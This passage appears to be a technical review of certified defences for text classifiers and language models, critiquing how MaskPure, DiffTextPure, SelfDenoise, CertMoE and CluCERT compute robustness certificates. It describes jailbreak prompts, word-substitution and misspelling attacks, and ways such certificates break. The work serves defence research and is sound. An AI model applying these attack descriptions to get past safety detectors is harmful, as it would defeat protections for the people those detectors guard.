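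For AG News, Gietz and Kalita used an existing classifier trained on intact news items. They fine-tuned only the filler, on the AG News training texts, so that its guesses would read like news. The filler is trained to predict the original words, and its loss does not depend on the classifier. This loss is the counterpart of the pixel loss, which was the weaker of the two losses in Salman and colleagues' experiments.

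The table compares MaskPure with RanMASK on AG News. The last column gives the radius limit for a 40-word text.

| Masking rate | MaskPure accuracy | MaskPure reported median | RanMASK accuracy | RanMASK reported median | Radius limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.0% | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| 30% | 96.2% | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 95.4% | 1 | 95.7% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 94.0% | 2 | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
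| 70% | 93.1% | 2 | 94.5% | 2 | 1 |

All six of MaskPure's medians are one word above the limit. This is clearest at 10% masking, where no vote share can certify even one changed word. Gietz and Kalita set β equal to p, as Zeng and colleagues did, but this doesn't help because the left side of the test is then p − 0.9p, which can't exceed 0.1.

Gietz and Kalita say that they followed a process similar to RanMASK's, so they probably inherited its apparent error of returning the first radius that fails. Subtracting one from their reported radii gives a median radius of zero up to 50% masking and one word at 60% and 70%. Even that one word depends on the shortcut of setting β to p. To certify one word at 60% masking, the shortcut requires a vote share of 0.83, while a valid certificate requires 0.90. At 70%, the thresholds are 0.71 and 0.80.

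Gietz and Kalita's table doesn't support their claim that MaskPure is more efficient than RanMASK. They note that MaskPure reaches its highest median at 60% masking and RanMASK reaches its highest at 90%. But the two systems have the same reported median at every rate that appears for both, and RanMASK's higher medians come from rates above 70%, for which there are no MaskPure results. They also note that MaskPure at 10% roughly matches RanMASK at 40%, but both of those medians are zero once corrected, so the match isn't evidence of efficiency. Lighter masking wouldn't save much computation either, because a masked copy is as long as the original and BERT can fill all the gaps in one pass.

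MaskPure describes the comparison as "not entirely fair", because RanMASK used RoBERTa and MaskPure used the older BERT. At 70% masking, MaskPure's accuracy is only 1.4 points lower than RanMASK's, despite the weaker model and a classifier that never trained on damaged text. With test sets of about 1,000 texts, that difference could be due to chance. For news topics, filling in the masked words may therefore work almost as well as fine-tuning the classifier on masked text.

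The table can't confirm this, because it has no results for the same classifier on unfilled copies. At 70% masking, many news items might keep enough topic words for an ordinary classifier to classify them correctly without a filler. The medians don't help, because the limit is one word at both 60% and 70% masking, and any reasonably good base classifier would reach it. A proper test would use masking rates of 80% to 95% and compare results on each copy with the masks left in, with the masks removed, and with the gaps filled.

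In tests against attack programs, MaskPure used 11 copies at 30% masking, a rate at which no prediction can have a certified radius above zero. On AG News, the TextFooler attack with 50 candidate synonyms per word reduced an undefended BERT classifier's accuracy to 16.5%. With MaskPure, accuracy under attack was 53.5% when it averaged the classifier's scores, 69.3% when it reported each label's share of the votes, and 84.0% when it reported only the winning label. The filler and classifier were the same in all three cases, so more than 30 points of the best result come from giving the attacker less information, as happened with RanMASK. Gietz and Kalita themselves call for attacks that cope better with majority votes.

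Another text denoiser, DiffuseDef, works inside the classifier. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, it adds noise to the encoder's output, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and averages several results. The survey reports gains against actual attacks. The masking certificate wouldn't apply to this design, because the encoder combines information from every word, including any the attacker changed, before the noise is added.

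### DiffTextPure: repairing prompts before a language model reads them

*DiffTextPure* (Chen et al., 2024) proposed a denoiser to protect large language models from jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. The denoiser is a separate module and does not need to be trained jointly with the model it protects. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (first version January 2025) developed the method further and added a certificate.

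DiffTextPure first damages the prompt by either masking each token with a fixed probability or replacing each token, with the same probability, with a random one from the vocabulary. It then repairs the prompt with either a language model instructed to do so or a diffusion language model. The repaired prompt goes to the protected language model or to a detector that judges whether the request is harmful.

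The certificates are for detectors. With GPT-4o as the detector and 10% random-token noise, the average certified radius on 50 harmful requests was 2.02 tokens. A majority vote can't certify even one changed token at such a low noise rate. The certificate is possible because the detector instead flags a prompt whenever its average score over all noisy copies is at least 0.000046, or about one flagged copy in 22,000.

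In the version with masks, if an attacker changes four tokens, the noise masks all four in one copy out of 10,000. A perfect detector would flag those copies, which is enough for a score of 0.0001, above the threshold. With five changed tokens, the score could fall to 0.00001, which is below the threshold, so the radius limit is four. To certify two tokens, the detector must flag more than 99.0% of the masked copies of the original prompt, and to certify three, more than 99.9%.

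A threshold this low is practical only if the detector almost never flags a damaged copy of a harmless prompt. The first version of the paper reports no false alarms on MTBench, a set of ordinary requests. A later version notes that the same set was also used to choose the threshold, so the result is not an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. In a check of six configurations, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average radius to zero. The 2.02-token figure therefore can't be compared with RanMASK's or CERT-ED's medians, which come from majority votes.

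Masks and random tokens gave similar results. In theory, random tokens certify at least as large a radius as masks for the same vote share, but the advantage almost vanishes with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The detector's accuracy mattered more in practice. With Llama-3-8B, the average radius was 1.82 with masks and 1.54 with random tokens, presumably because a mask shows the model which tokens are missing. With GPT-4o, the average radius was 2.00 with masks and 2.02 with random tokens.

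The abstract also claims protection against suffixes with an average length of 6.41 tokens. The later version explains that the defender first adds padding to the prompt, and that the certificate covers replacements of tokens within the padded region, not suffixes of arbitrary length. These averages don't show how much the denoiser contributes, because none comes with a figure for the same detector without it.

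Under a strong attack with full access to the defended system, three language models refused 80% to 88% of harmful requests with DiffTextPure and none without it. The later version calls such figures loose upper bounds, because a randomized defence can hinder the attack program without removing the weakness it exploits.

### Why a hidden word is harder to restore than a noisy pixel

Gaussian noise changes every pixel, but the noisy value still carries some information about the original. Neighbouring pixels often have similar colours, so a denoiser can combine them. Averaging 100 noisy pixels from a patch of clear sky reduces the noise by a factor of ten. Where several original images remain plausible, the output that minimises the expected squared error is their average. This average may be blurry, but the classifier can often still recognise the object.

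A mask hides a word completely, and the neighbouring words are not noisy versions of it. A denoiser that fills in the mask has to choose one word, because it cannot output an average of "worthwhile" and "tedious". The classifier then receives a normal sentence, with nothing to indicate that the decisive word was a guess.

Take the review "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" and mask its sentiment word:

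A [MASK] way to spend two hours

A filler would probably insert "great" or "good", and the classifier would correctly output "positive". But the negative review "A tedious way to spend two hours" produces the same masked sentence, so the filler inserts "great" again and the classifier's label is wrong.

With two of the seven words visible, each review has 21 possible copies, and the sentiment word is masked in 15 of them. Suppose the filler always produces a positive sentence when that word is masked. The "worthwhile" review then gets 21 correct votes and the "tedious" review gets 6, so the smoothed classifier misclassifies the second as positive. Choosing the filling at random helps only a little. If 80% of the random fillings are positive, the reviews get an average of 18 and 9 correct votes, and the "tedious" review is still misclassified.

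In a longer review, smoothing may even certify the mistake. Suppose a 40-word review has one negative word and 90% of the words are masked. The negative word is hidden in 90% of the copies, so the wrong label gets 90% of the votes, which is enough to certify it against four changed words.

No base classifier could avoid this error entirely, because the two reviews look identical when the sentiment word is masked. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* derives a bound for detectors from the same idea. Suppose that all the evidence that a request is harmful is in K tokens, and that the noise hides each token with probability q. All K tokens are then hidden in a fraction q^K of the noisy copies, and a detector that flags text only on evidence of harm can't flag those copies. The share of copies it flags is therefore at most 1 − q^K, however good the denoiser is.

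A filler can also add errors. Suppose that among reviews matching a masked copy, the missing word is "great" in 30% of cases, "dull", "tedious" and "terrible" in 20% each, and something neutral in 10%. A filler that picks the most probable word inserts "great", so the classifier outputs "positive", even though the missing word is negative in 60% of cases. A classifier trained on masked text doesn't have to choose a word, so it can learn that this fragment usually comes from a negative review and output "negative" every time. A filler that samples words according to their probability would produce a negative sentence in 60% of the copies, which is better than always inserting "great" but gives a lower vote share for negative reviews than classifying the fragment directly.

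A similar reversal occurs in DiffTextPure's own example, where a prompt asking how to "hack into" a corporate network becomes, after noise and repair, one asking how to "log into" it. The paper counts this as a success, since the language model then answers a harmless question. It explains that the denoiser favours text that is common in its training data, where harmful requests are rare. With masks, all completions that match the visible words are equally compatible with the damaged copy, so a filler can choose between them only by this preference for common text. But the repair also removes the evidence that a detector needs to flag the original request, which lowers the vote share on which the certificate depends.

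The denoiser's rewriting of harmful requests into harmless ones may also explain an odd result in the same paper. When an attack placed five worked examples before the harmful request, the language model Vicuna refused 66% of the prompts without a defence, but only 16% with DiffTextPure's random-token noise. The scoring program searches for standard refusal phrases, so it counts an answer to a harmlessly rewritten request as a failure of the defence. We can't tell how many of the failures were of this kind without checking the answers.

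Wrong guesses matter less in topic classification, where several visible words often indicate the same label. If the mask covers "college" in "Season grades for every college football team this fall", a denoiser might fill in "professional" or "local", but the text is still about sport. Gietz and Kalita computed certificates only for AG News, so MaskPure's certified results come from this easier kind of task.

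Salman and colleagues' stability loss suggests training the filler to preserve the classifier's label instead of the original word. In the example with three negative words, such a filler would learn to write any one of them instead of "great". Training it is harder than for images, because a small change to the filler's weights usually doesn't change the words it chooses, which leaves no gradient to follow. Training could instead reward fillings that keep the label, much as CR-UTP rewards useful prompts. Neither MaskPure nor DiffTextPure trains its denoiser this way. To choose its words, the filler would have to infer the label from the visible text, which is much the same task that a classifier fine-tuned on masked text learns. It would therefore be useful mainly when the defender can't change the classifier.

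## SelfDenoise: one language model that repairs the text and classifies it

MaskPure and DiffTextPure each put a second model in front of the classifier. A large language model can do both jobs, because it can fill gaps in a sentence or classify it, depending on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues built SelfDenoise on this idea in 2023, for defenders who can prompt a language model but can't retrain it. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), from a largely overlapping team, reports the same classification experiments and adds tests on jailbreaks.

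### From masked copy to vote

SelfDenoise labels a text in four steps:

1. It masks a fixed share of the words at random, many times over, as RanMASK does.
2. It repairs each masked copy.
3. It prompts the language model to classify each repaired copy.
4. It returns the most common label.

At low masking rates, the language model repairs the text by filling the gaps. At high rates, a program instead deletes the [MASK] tokens and passes on the remaining words, a step called *mask removal*. Zhang and colleagues switch to mask removal because a completion based on very few visible words may mean something quite different from the original. With 90% of a 20-word review masked, the model would have to write 18 words around the two left visible. Ji and colleagues put the switch at a masking rate of 60% in their main text and 70% in their appendix, but the discrepancy doesn't matter because the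 experiments on certified accuracy never selected 60%.

The language model is Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. The filling prompt for SST-2 contains instructions to "replace each mask word [MASK] in the input sentence with a suitable word" and to produce a natural sentence of the same length, along with two worked examples. In one example, "[MASK] reassembled from [MASK] cutting-room [MASK] of any [MASK] daytime [MASK]" becomes "apparently reassembled from the cutting-room floor of any given daytime soap".

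The first example masks five of 11 words (45%), and the second masks five of 16 (31%). In both, the completion is the original sentence. The second completion restores "stirring" in a description of a film, a word that can't be inferred from the others, though the visible word "funny" already suggests a positive review. Alpaca can learn from the examples what a repaired review should look like, but not how to recover the hidden words.

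The filling prompt for AG News asks for exactly one word per mask and, unlike the one for SST-2, has no examples. The classification prompt for AG News gives four complete news items as examples, one for each topic, while the one for SST-2 has none. Neither classification prompt explains what [MASK] means, which puts RanMASK at a disadvantage in this comparison because its copies reach Alpaca with the masks still in them.

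Alpaca rewrites the whole sentence instead of inserting words into fixed slots, so it may change a visible word or return a sentence of the wrong length. This doesn't affect the certificate, since the new sentence still depends only on the masked copy. Alpaca generates text by beam search, which tracks the most probable partial sentences (here two) and involves no randomness, so the same masked copy always produces the same repaired text.

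The pseudocode in Ji and colleagues' paper omits the repair step between masking and classification, so it would describe RanMASK instead. This is presumably a mistake, because the paper's equation includes the repair step.

### The reported gains in certified accuracy

Zhang and colleagues compared SelfDenoise with RanMASK on SST-2 and AG News, using Alpaca without fine-tuning for both methods. Their version of RanMASK, in which Alpaca classifies the masked copies directly, is much weaker than the fine-tuned RoBERTa that Zeng and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues used 100 test texts per dataset and 500 masked copies of each text to compute the lower bound on the vote share. They expressed the radius d as a percentage of the words in the text, from 1% to 10%.

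SelfDenoise had the higher certified accuracy at every d on both datasets. At d = 5%, the paper reports a lead of 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News.

These can't be percentage points, because each of the 100 texts is worth one point and any difference would be a whole number. The paper also reports relative gains elsewhere, describing a rise in accuracy under attack from 57.0% to 64.5% as a 13.2% improvement (7.5 divided by 57.0).

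If the certified gains are relative too, only a few pairs of whole numbers fit them:

| Dataset | Reported gain | Certified accuracies that fit (RanMASK → SelfDenoise) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 11.5% | 26 → 29, 52 → 58, 61 → 68, 78 → 87, 87 → 97 |
| AG News | 26.3% | 19 → 24, 38 → 48, 57 → 72, 76 → 96 |

The highest pairs are implausible. In a separate sample of 200, Alpaca labelled 89% of the reviews and 85% of the news items correctly when the text was intact. With most of the words masked, SelfDenoise is unlikely to certify that large a share of texts, or even close to it. Excluding those pairs leaves a gain of 3 to 7 points on SST-2 and 5 to 15 on AG News. A gain of three texts out of 100 could easily be due to chance, and each experiment was run only once.

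A fine-tuned encoder probably does better than SelfDenoise. Once the apparent one-word error is corrected, RanMASK's fine-tuned RoBERTa certifies at least half of the news items against changes to four words, about a tenth of a typical text. At half that radius, SelfDenoise probably certifies 24%, 48% or 72% of them, so it could match the encoder only if 72% is the correct figure.

The absolute values may also be too high for both methods. Zhang and colleagues calculate β as Zeng and colleagues do, so they probably set it equal to p. At 80% masking, this lowers the vote share needed to certify one changed word from 0.70 to 0.625.

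### Filling ends where the budget reaches one word

An attacker can only change whole words, so in a 20-word review, d = 5% allows one changed word and d = 4% allows none. The table shows how long a text must be for each d to allow one changed word. It also lists the masking rate that Zhang and colleagues selected for each d on separate validation texts, and how SelfDenoise repairs copies masked at that rate.

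| d | Length at which d reaches one word | SST-2, RanMASK | SST-2, SelfDenoise | AG News, RanMASK | AG News, SelfDenoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 words | 10% | 20%, filled | 20% | 50%, filled |
| 2% | 50 words | 10% | 20%, filled | 20% | 50%, filled |
| 3% | 34 words | 10% | 30%, filled | 70% | 70%, removed |
| 4% | 25 words | 10% | 30%, filled | 70% | 80%, removed |
| 5% | 20 words | 80% | 70%, removed | 80% | 80%, removed |
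| 6% | 17 words | 80% | 80%, removed | 80% | 80%, removed |
| 7% | 15 words | 80% | 80%, removed | 90% | 90%, removed |
| 8% | 13 words | 80% | 90%, removed | 90% | 90%, removed |
| 9% | 12 words | 80% | 90%, removed | 90% | 90%, removed |
| 10% | 10 words | 80% | 90%, removed | 90% | 90%, removed |

SelfDenoise fills in masked words only in the rows where the budget for a text of typical length (about 19 words on SST-2 and 38 on AG News) is less than one word. Once the budget reaches about one word, it removes the masks instead.

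Filling couldn't have certified real changes at the selected rates anyway. Every rate at which SelfDenoise filled the gaps lies between 20% and 50%, where the radius limit is zero. (At 50%, rounding can hide a word in slightly more than half of the copies when the number of words is odd, but then nearly every copy would have to receive the right label.)

In those rows, the program must have rounded a budget of less than one word down to zero. With no changed words, Δ is zero and the test becomes p > 0.5, which any text passes if the correct label wins a clear majority. Certified accuracy at d = 1% is then little more than ordinary accuracy on unaltered text.

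Zhang and colleagues refer to RanMASK's certification procedure for their own certificates, and an apparent error in that procedure would make the radius one word too large. A 19-word review whose true radius is zero would then count as certified up to d = 5%. Adding one to the radius gives the same answer as rounding the budget down, except when the budget is exactly a whole number of words. Under either calculation, the filled copies of that review provide no guarantee against a changed word.

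RanMASK's masking rates support this reading. They jump from 10% to 80% on SST-2 at d = 5%, and from 20% to 70% on AG News at d = 3%, the same values of d at which SelfDenoise stops filling. RanMASK has no repair step, so the jump must come from the certificate. Light masking is best while the budget is zero because it gives the highest accuracy, but it can't certify anything once the budget reaches one word.

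The gains quoted for d = 5% therefore come from removing the masks. On AG News, both methods masked 80% of the words, and the only difference was that SelfDenoise deleted the [MASK] tokens before classification. On SST-2, the masking rates differed (70% and 80%), but SelfDenoise again did not fill in any masked words. One line of code could have produced both gains without any extra call to the language model.

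AG News provides the stronger evidence because most news items have a budget of one or two words at d = 5%. On SST-2, roughly half of the reviews are shorter than 20 words, so their budget is still zero. For those reviews, part of the gain is only better accuracy on masked copies.

Mask removal may also make heavier masking worthwhile. From d = 8% on SST-2, the best rate was 90% for SelfDenoise and 80% for RanMASK. To certify one changed word in a 20-word review, the vote share must exceed 0.70 at 80% masking but only 0.60 at 90%, where two words remain visible. RanMASK apparently didn't benefit from the lower threshold because Alpaca did too badly on two words surrounded by 18 placeholders. The difference in selected rates could also be noise if the validation scores were close.

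SelfDenoise's curve on SST-2 combines the results of five smoothed classifiers, with masking rates of 20%, 30%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and its curve on AG News combines four, so no single classifier achieves the whole curve. The image studies in the previous section also chose the best noise level for each radius, and SelfDenoise follows good practice by choosing the rates on validation texts. But a defender has to deploy one rate. Masking 20% of the words certifies nothing, and masking 90% probably lowers accuracy on unaltered texts.

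Zhang and colleagues mention trying several masking rates on the same text. Each certificate applies only to the classifier that uses the masking rate it was computed for. A system that chose the rate for each text would also have to certify that choice, as Sun and colleagues did for noise levels in images.

### Accuracy under attack, with 5% of the words masked

For the tests against attack programs, Zhang and colleagues masked only 5% of the words, because they found on validation texts that light masking resisted attacks better. At this rate SelfDenoise does fill in the masked words. The attacks could change up to 10% of the words in each of 200 texts. DeepWordBug mainly misspells words, while TextBugger both misspells and substitutes them.

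| Dataset | Method | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Alpaca alone | 89.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| SST-2 | SAFER | 85.0% | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | RanMASK | 84.0% | 52.5% | 48.0% |
| SST-2 | SelfDenoise | 90.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| AG News | Alpaca alone | 85.0% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| AG News | SAFER | 83.0% | 55.5% | 53.0% |
| AG News | RanMASK | 82.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
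| AG News | SelfDenoise | 84.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

SelfDenoise beat RanMASK by 7.5 to 13 points under attack. Most of these differences are too large to be due to chance in a sample of 200, but SelfDenoise's lead over SAFER under TextBugger on SST-2 is only three texts. The vote hides useful information from the attacker, but it is unlikely to explain the gain, because RanMASK also uses one and did hardly better than undefended Alpaca under DeepWordBug.

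The masks hide few of the altered words, so filling in the masked words can undo only a small part of the damage. In a 20-word review with two altered words and one mask, 90% of the masked copies still show both alterations. In a 40-word news item with four altered words and two masks, 81% of the copies show all four.

A more likely explanation is that Alpaca corrects words that are still visible. It is prompted to write a natural and coherent sentence, so when it rewrites a review containing "w0rthwhile", it may well write "worthwhile". The defence would then work mostly as a spelling corrector, with the random masks contributing little. Having Alpaca rewrite the attacked text without any masking would test this, but neither paper includes that experiment. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, by Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, also studies self-denoising against character-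 and word-level edits, using Llama 3 and Flan-T5, but the edits are made to the task instructions.

This kind of correction can't contribute to the certificate, which counts every copy with a visible altered word as misclassified. At 5% masking, no prediction in the table has a certified radius above zero. The version of SelfDenoise that resisted attacks is therefore different from the versions that certified a radius of at least one word, and neither paper reports how the heavily masked versions perform under attack.

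Ji and colleagues also used SelfDenoise to protect Vicuna, a chat model, on 50 harmful requests. Under an attack aimed at the defended system, Vicuna refused 68% of the requests with SelfDenoise at 30% masking, compared with 66% with RanMASK and 28% with no defense. These results are empirical and have no certificate.

### Do the guessed words help, or only the missing placeholders?

The results on unattacked text suggest that the [MASK] tokens themselves reduce Alpaca's accuracy. With just 5% of the words masked, RanMASK lost five points on SST-2 and three on AG News. Each word is still visible in 95% of the copies, so the vote loses hardly any information about the text. Unless the drop is due to chance, it must come from the [MASK] tokens. SelfDenoise replaced them with ordinary words and recovered all five points on SST-2 and two of the three on AG News.

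It is unsurprising that Alpaca struggles, because LLaMA learned to predict the next word of ordinary text, and [MASK] doesn't have the special meaning for it that it has for BERT or RoBERTa. At 90% masking, a 40-word news item contains 36 copies of [MASK] and four real words.

Filling in the masked words and removing the masks both take the placeholders out of the classifier's input. Comparing filling with RanMASK therefore doesn't separate the benefit of losing the placeholders from any benefit of the guessed words. That would require comparing filling with mask removal at the same masking rate. Ji and colleagues write that removal gives "much better empirical performance" at high rates, but they publish no figures for this, and there are none for removal at low rates either.

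In principle, filling in the hidden words should help little when the same model also classifies the text, because Alpaca guesses them using knowledge of language that it could apply directly to the incomplete text. As with MaskPure, any benefit would come from giving the classifier a complete sentence, though the model may guess sentiment words wrongly.

A drawback of mask removal is that it discards the positions of the visible words. Suppose a masked copy of "not as slow as the first film and often very good" shows only "not" and "good". Removing the masks leaves "not good", which sounds negative, although the original is positive. The masks would have shown that the two words are far apart. RoBERTa can learn to use this information through masked fine-tuning, and in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, masks and deletion gave fairly similar results on news items. So mask removal probably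 helps most with models that have never trained on masks, or with long texts, where even fine-tuned RoBERTa had trouble with hundreds of placeholders.

A defender who already removes the masks could instead delete each word independently, as CERT-ED does, to get a certificate that also covers insertions and deletions. This wouldn't require training because CERT-ED's theorem holds for any base classifier. However, some votes on short texts would be wasted because the copies would be empty. If each word is deleted with 90% probability, about 12% of the copies of a 20-word review contain no words.

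In a simple direct comparison, researchers could draw one set of masked copies at masking rates of 70%, 80% and 90%, then have the same language model classify each copy with the masks left in, with the masks removed and with the missing words filled in. A fourth version should leave the masks in and add a sentence to the prompt explaining that [MASK] stands for a missing word. If that sentence closed most of the gap between the first and third versions, much of SelfDenoise's advantage would come from the baseline's prompt not explaining the masks.

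The worked examples in the prompt could also be masked. The four news items in the AG News prompt are all complete, so they don't show Alpaca how to classify a fragment of four words. Masking them would be a prompt-based counterpart of noise-augmented fine-tuning. The certificate would remain valid as long as the examples were fixed in advance, as it does for the prompts that CR-UTP finds by search.

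### A rerun with newer models

*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reran RanMASK and SelfDenoise on three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. In this version of SelfDenoise, a separate model, Qwen3-8B, filled in the masked words before the mixture-of-experts model classified the text. The masking rate was 20%, so SelfDenoise used filling throughout. Each result below comes from 100 texts. A certificate counts as broken if any of three attack programs changed the label while staying within the certified radius.

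| Classifier | Dataset | Certified, RanMASK | Certified, SelfDenoise | Broken, RanMASK | Broken, SelfDenoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | SST-2 | 94% | 96% | 33.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | AG News | 89% | 84% | 10.1% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | SST-2 | 89% | 86% | 39.3% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | AG News | 72% | 65% | 30.1% | 13.9% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | SST-2 | 94% | 90% | 36.2% | 35.6% |
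| Phi-3.5-MoE | AG News | 89% | 89% | 7.9% | 20.2% |

Filling raised the share of certified texts in one of the six comparisons, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The differences are small for samples of 100 texts, but filling did not show the consistent advantage that SelfDenoise had with Alpaca. Placeholders may cause fewer errors in the newer classifiers, which would leave less for filling to correct.

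The certificates can't be valid, because the radius limit at 20% masking is zero. One of the broken RanMASK certificates is for a 12-word sentence that calls a film "one of the most honest" about Hollywood. Each masked copy keeps nine of the 12 words, so "honest" appears in three-quarters of the copies. TextFooler replaced "honest" with "franco" and changed the label.

The smoothing theorem does not require a model to have a fixed path of computation, and a mixture-of-experts model is a single function from texts to labels however it routes its tokens. Wang and colleagues argue that smoothing does require a fixed path. They attribute the broken certificates to the mixture-of-experts architecture because a changed word can send tokens through different sub-networks.

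The certificates more likely failed because of how the program computed the radius. Wang and colleagues estimate the counterpart of β by sampling, an invalid shortcut that Zeng and colleagues also took. Even an estimate equal to p would be too high to certify a changed word at this masking rate, so either the estimate was lower than p or the program returned a radius one word too large. The second explanation would also account for the high certified shares and for RanMASK's impossible medians at light masking. Sampling error can't explain the failures on SST-2, because attacks broke 33% to 39% of the certificates there and the procedure allowed for an error rate of only 10%.

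This rerun therefore roughly compares filling in the masks with leaving them in place on lightly masked text. It doesn't test removing the masks, which would need masking rates of 70% or more.

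## CluCERT: synonym filling and a test of the certificate

SelfDenoise uses a language model to guess the hidden words, and a wrong guess can turn a negative review into a positive one. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by filling the gaps with synonyms and discarding copies whose meaning has changed. They report larger certified radii than RanMASK or SelfDenoise. But a program needs access to a hidden word to look up its synonyms, and the certificate requires that the program not have that access.

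### From full text to vote

CluCERT labels a text in four steps:

1. It shortens the text. A language model sorts the words into four levels of importance, in response to several differently worded prompts, and the program keeps a fixed number of the most important ones. In the paper's example, a 15-word sentence about an airline becomes "The response delayed flights was thoughtful and showed genuine concern passengers".
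2. It masks random words of the shortened text and replaces each with a similar word. One copy in the example has "travel" for "flights" and "care" for "concern". The replacements come mainly from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, with additions from word vectors and specialist word lists.
3. It filters the copies. The program turns each copy into a vector that represents its meaning, sorts the vectors into clusters and keeps the largest cluster. The paper also describes a BERT model that scores each copy's similarity to the original, with a threshold below which the program drops the copy.
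4. A language model classifies the remaining copies, and the program computes the label and the certified radius from their votes.

The paper doesn't explain whether the similarity threshold is used in addition to the clustering or is how the clustering is done. Its main text also doesn't give values for the masking rate, the length of the shortened text or the threshold, and it doesn't link to any code.

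### The reported radii

Wang and colleagues tested 2,000 texts each from SST-2, AG News and GSM8K, with 1,000 copies per text and GPT-3.5 as the classifier. GSM8K contains mathematical word problems, and the label is the numerical answer. The table gives the average certified radius, measured in words.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
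| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

According to the paper, the two older methods also received the shortened texts. All the radii therefore count changed words in a shortened text and aren't comparable with those in earlier sections.

More than half of CluCERT's lead over SelfDenoise remains without clustering, so most of it probably comes from the synonyms. Clustering adds 0.07 words to the radius on SST-2, 0.13 on AG News and 0.11 on GSM8K. I used the spread of radii reported in the paper to estimate roughly whether these gains could be due to chance. If the versions with and without clustering had been tested on separate samples, the gains would be about 1.5 standard errors on SST-2 and AG News and nearly three on GSM8K. Both versions likely ran on the same texts, which would probably make the evidence somewhat stronger.

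CluCERT has other problems, but it doesn't repeat RanMASK's apparent error of one word, because its printed procedure returns the largest radius that passes the test.

### A synonym reveals the hidden word

CluCERT's proof, like those for the earlier methods, relies on copies in which the masks cover every changed word. It assumes that the repaired versions of such a copy are identical before and after the attack, so the classifier gives them the same label.

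This would follow if the filler used only the masked copy, which is the only input the formal definition gives it. But the illustration accompanying the definition masks B and D in the text "A B C D E" and fills the gaps with B′ and D′, which it describes as "substitutes for B and D". A program given only "A [MASK] C [MASK] E" would have no basis for choosing those two words. In the airline example, "passengers" becomes "travelers". The paper also stresses that its replacements need no language model, which leaves the hidden word as the only obvious thing to look up. It mentions "context-predicted words" as another possible filling, but doesn't include them in its description of the experiments.

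A five-word review shows what goes wrong:

Critics found the plot gripping

With two words visible, there are ten possible copies. "Gripping" is visible in four and hidden in six. Suppose the synonym filler replaces it with "absorbing" in those six. All ten copies then contain a positive word, and the classifier labels them all positive. The vote share is 1 and the overlap probability for one changed word is 0.4, so the test gives 0.6 and certifies the review for one word.

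Now an attacker changes "gripping" to "tedious". The table compares CluCERT's filler with a filler that uses only the visible words and guesses "clever" as the last word of both reviews.

| | Copies | Original | After the attack, synonym filler | After the attack, context filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word visible | 4 | positive | "tedious", negative | "tedious", negative |
| Last word hidden | 6 | positive | "boring", negative | "clever", positive |
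| Positive votes | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The proof allows for the loss of four votes. The context filler loses exactly four and the label does not change, as the certificate guarantees. The synonym filler loses all ten because the masks no longer hide the change from the classifier. If the attacker may use any word, every copy can change, so the overlap probability no longer limits how many votes are lost and no radius above zero is valid.

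The attacker could also use a misspelling such as "gripp1ng" instead of a word with the opposite meaning. WordNet has no entry for this string, so if the program leaves a word in place when it finds no synonym, the misspelling appears in all ten copies.

The same leak would raise the measured vote share. A copy with most of its words replaced by synonyms is still close to the full text, so it is much easier to classify than a few visible words or a model's guess at the full text from those words. CluCERT's noise then resembles SAFER's, but SAFER's certificate accounts for differences between synonym lists, while CluCERT uses the masking bound, which is correct only if the hidden words have no influence.

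### Shortening lets one edit move many words

The shortening step has a similar flaw, because the language model reads the whole text before it ranks the words. Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they write that the radius applies to the shortened text. But an attacker would normally edit the full text before the system shortens it, and one such edit can change many positions in the shortened version.

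In the airline example, the full sentence begins "The airline's response to the delayed flights", and shortening drops "airline's". If an attacker replaces "airline's" with "belated", and the language model ranks the new word above "passengers", the shortened text becomes "The belated response delayed flights was thoughtful and showed genuine concern". It still has 11 words, but the words after "belated" have each moved one place to the right. The masking certificate compares texts position by position, so it counts this single edit as ten changed words.

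An edit can also be harmless if it affects only a word that shortening drops anyway and leaves the ranking unchanged. But a language model produces the ranking, and the certificate does not bound how an edit changes the model's output.

### Discarding copies changes what the votes measure

The similarity filter would break the certificate even with a valid filler. In the five-word review, the context filler leaves six positive copies after the attack, all versions of "Critics found the plot clever", perhaps with different guesses in the other gaps. The filter compares these with the text it received, which now ends in "tedious", and may well discard all six as too different in meaning. If it does, the four copies that contain "tedious" decide the vote, and the label changes to negative.

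A filter could avoid this by judging each copy only from its visible words and their filling. The program would still have to calculate the vote share with the same denominator as the overlap probability, which is a fraction of all the copies. CluCERT's vote share is a fraction of only the copies it keeps. If the filter keeps 60% of the copies and 90% of these get the right label, its vote share would be 0.90, but only 54% of all the copies are known to support the label.

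A valid calculation can count each discarded copy as a vote for an extra label, "no answer". In this example, the right label then leads the wrong one by 48 percentage points. If the classifier would have labeled 60% of the discarded copies correctly and 40% incorrectly, keeping them would have raised the lead to 56 points. Filtering therefore helps a valid certificate only when the classifier would have labeled more of the discarded copies incorrectly than correctly.

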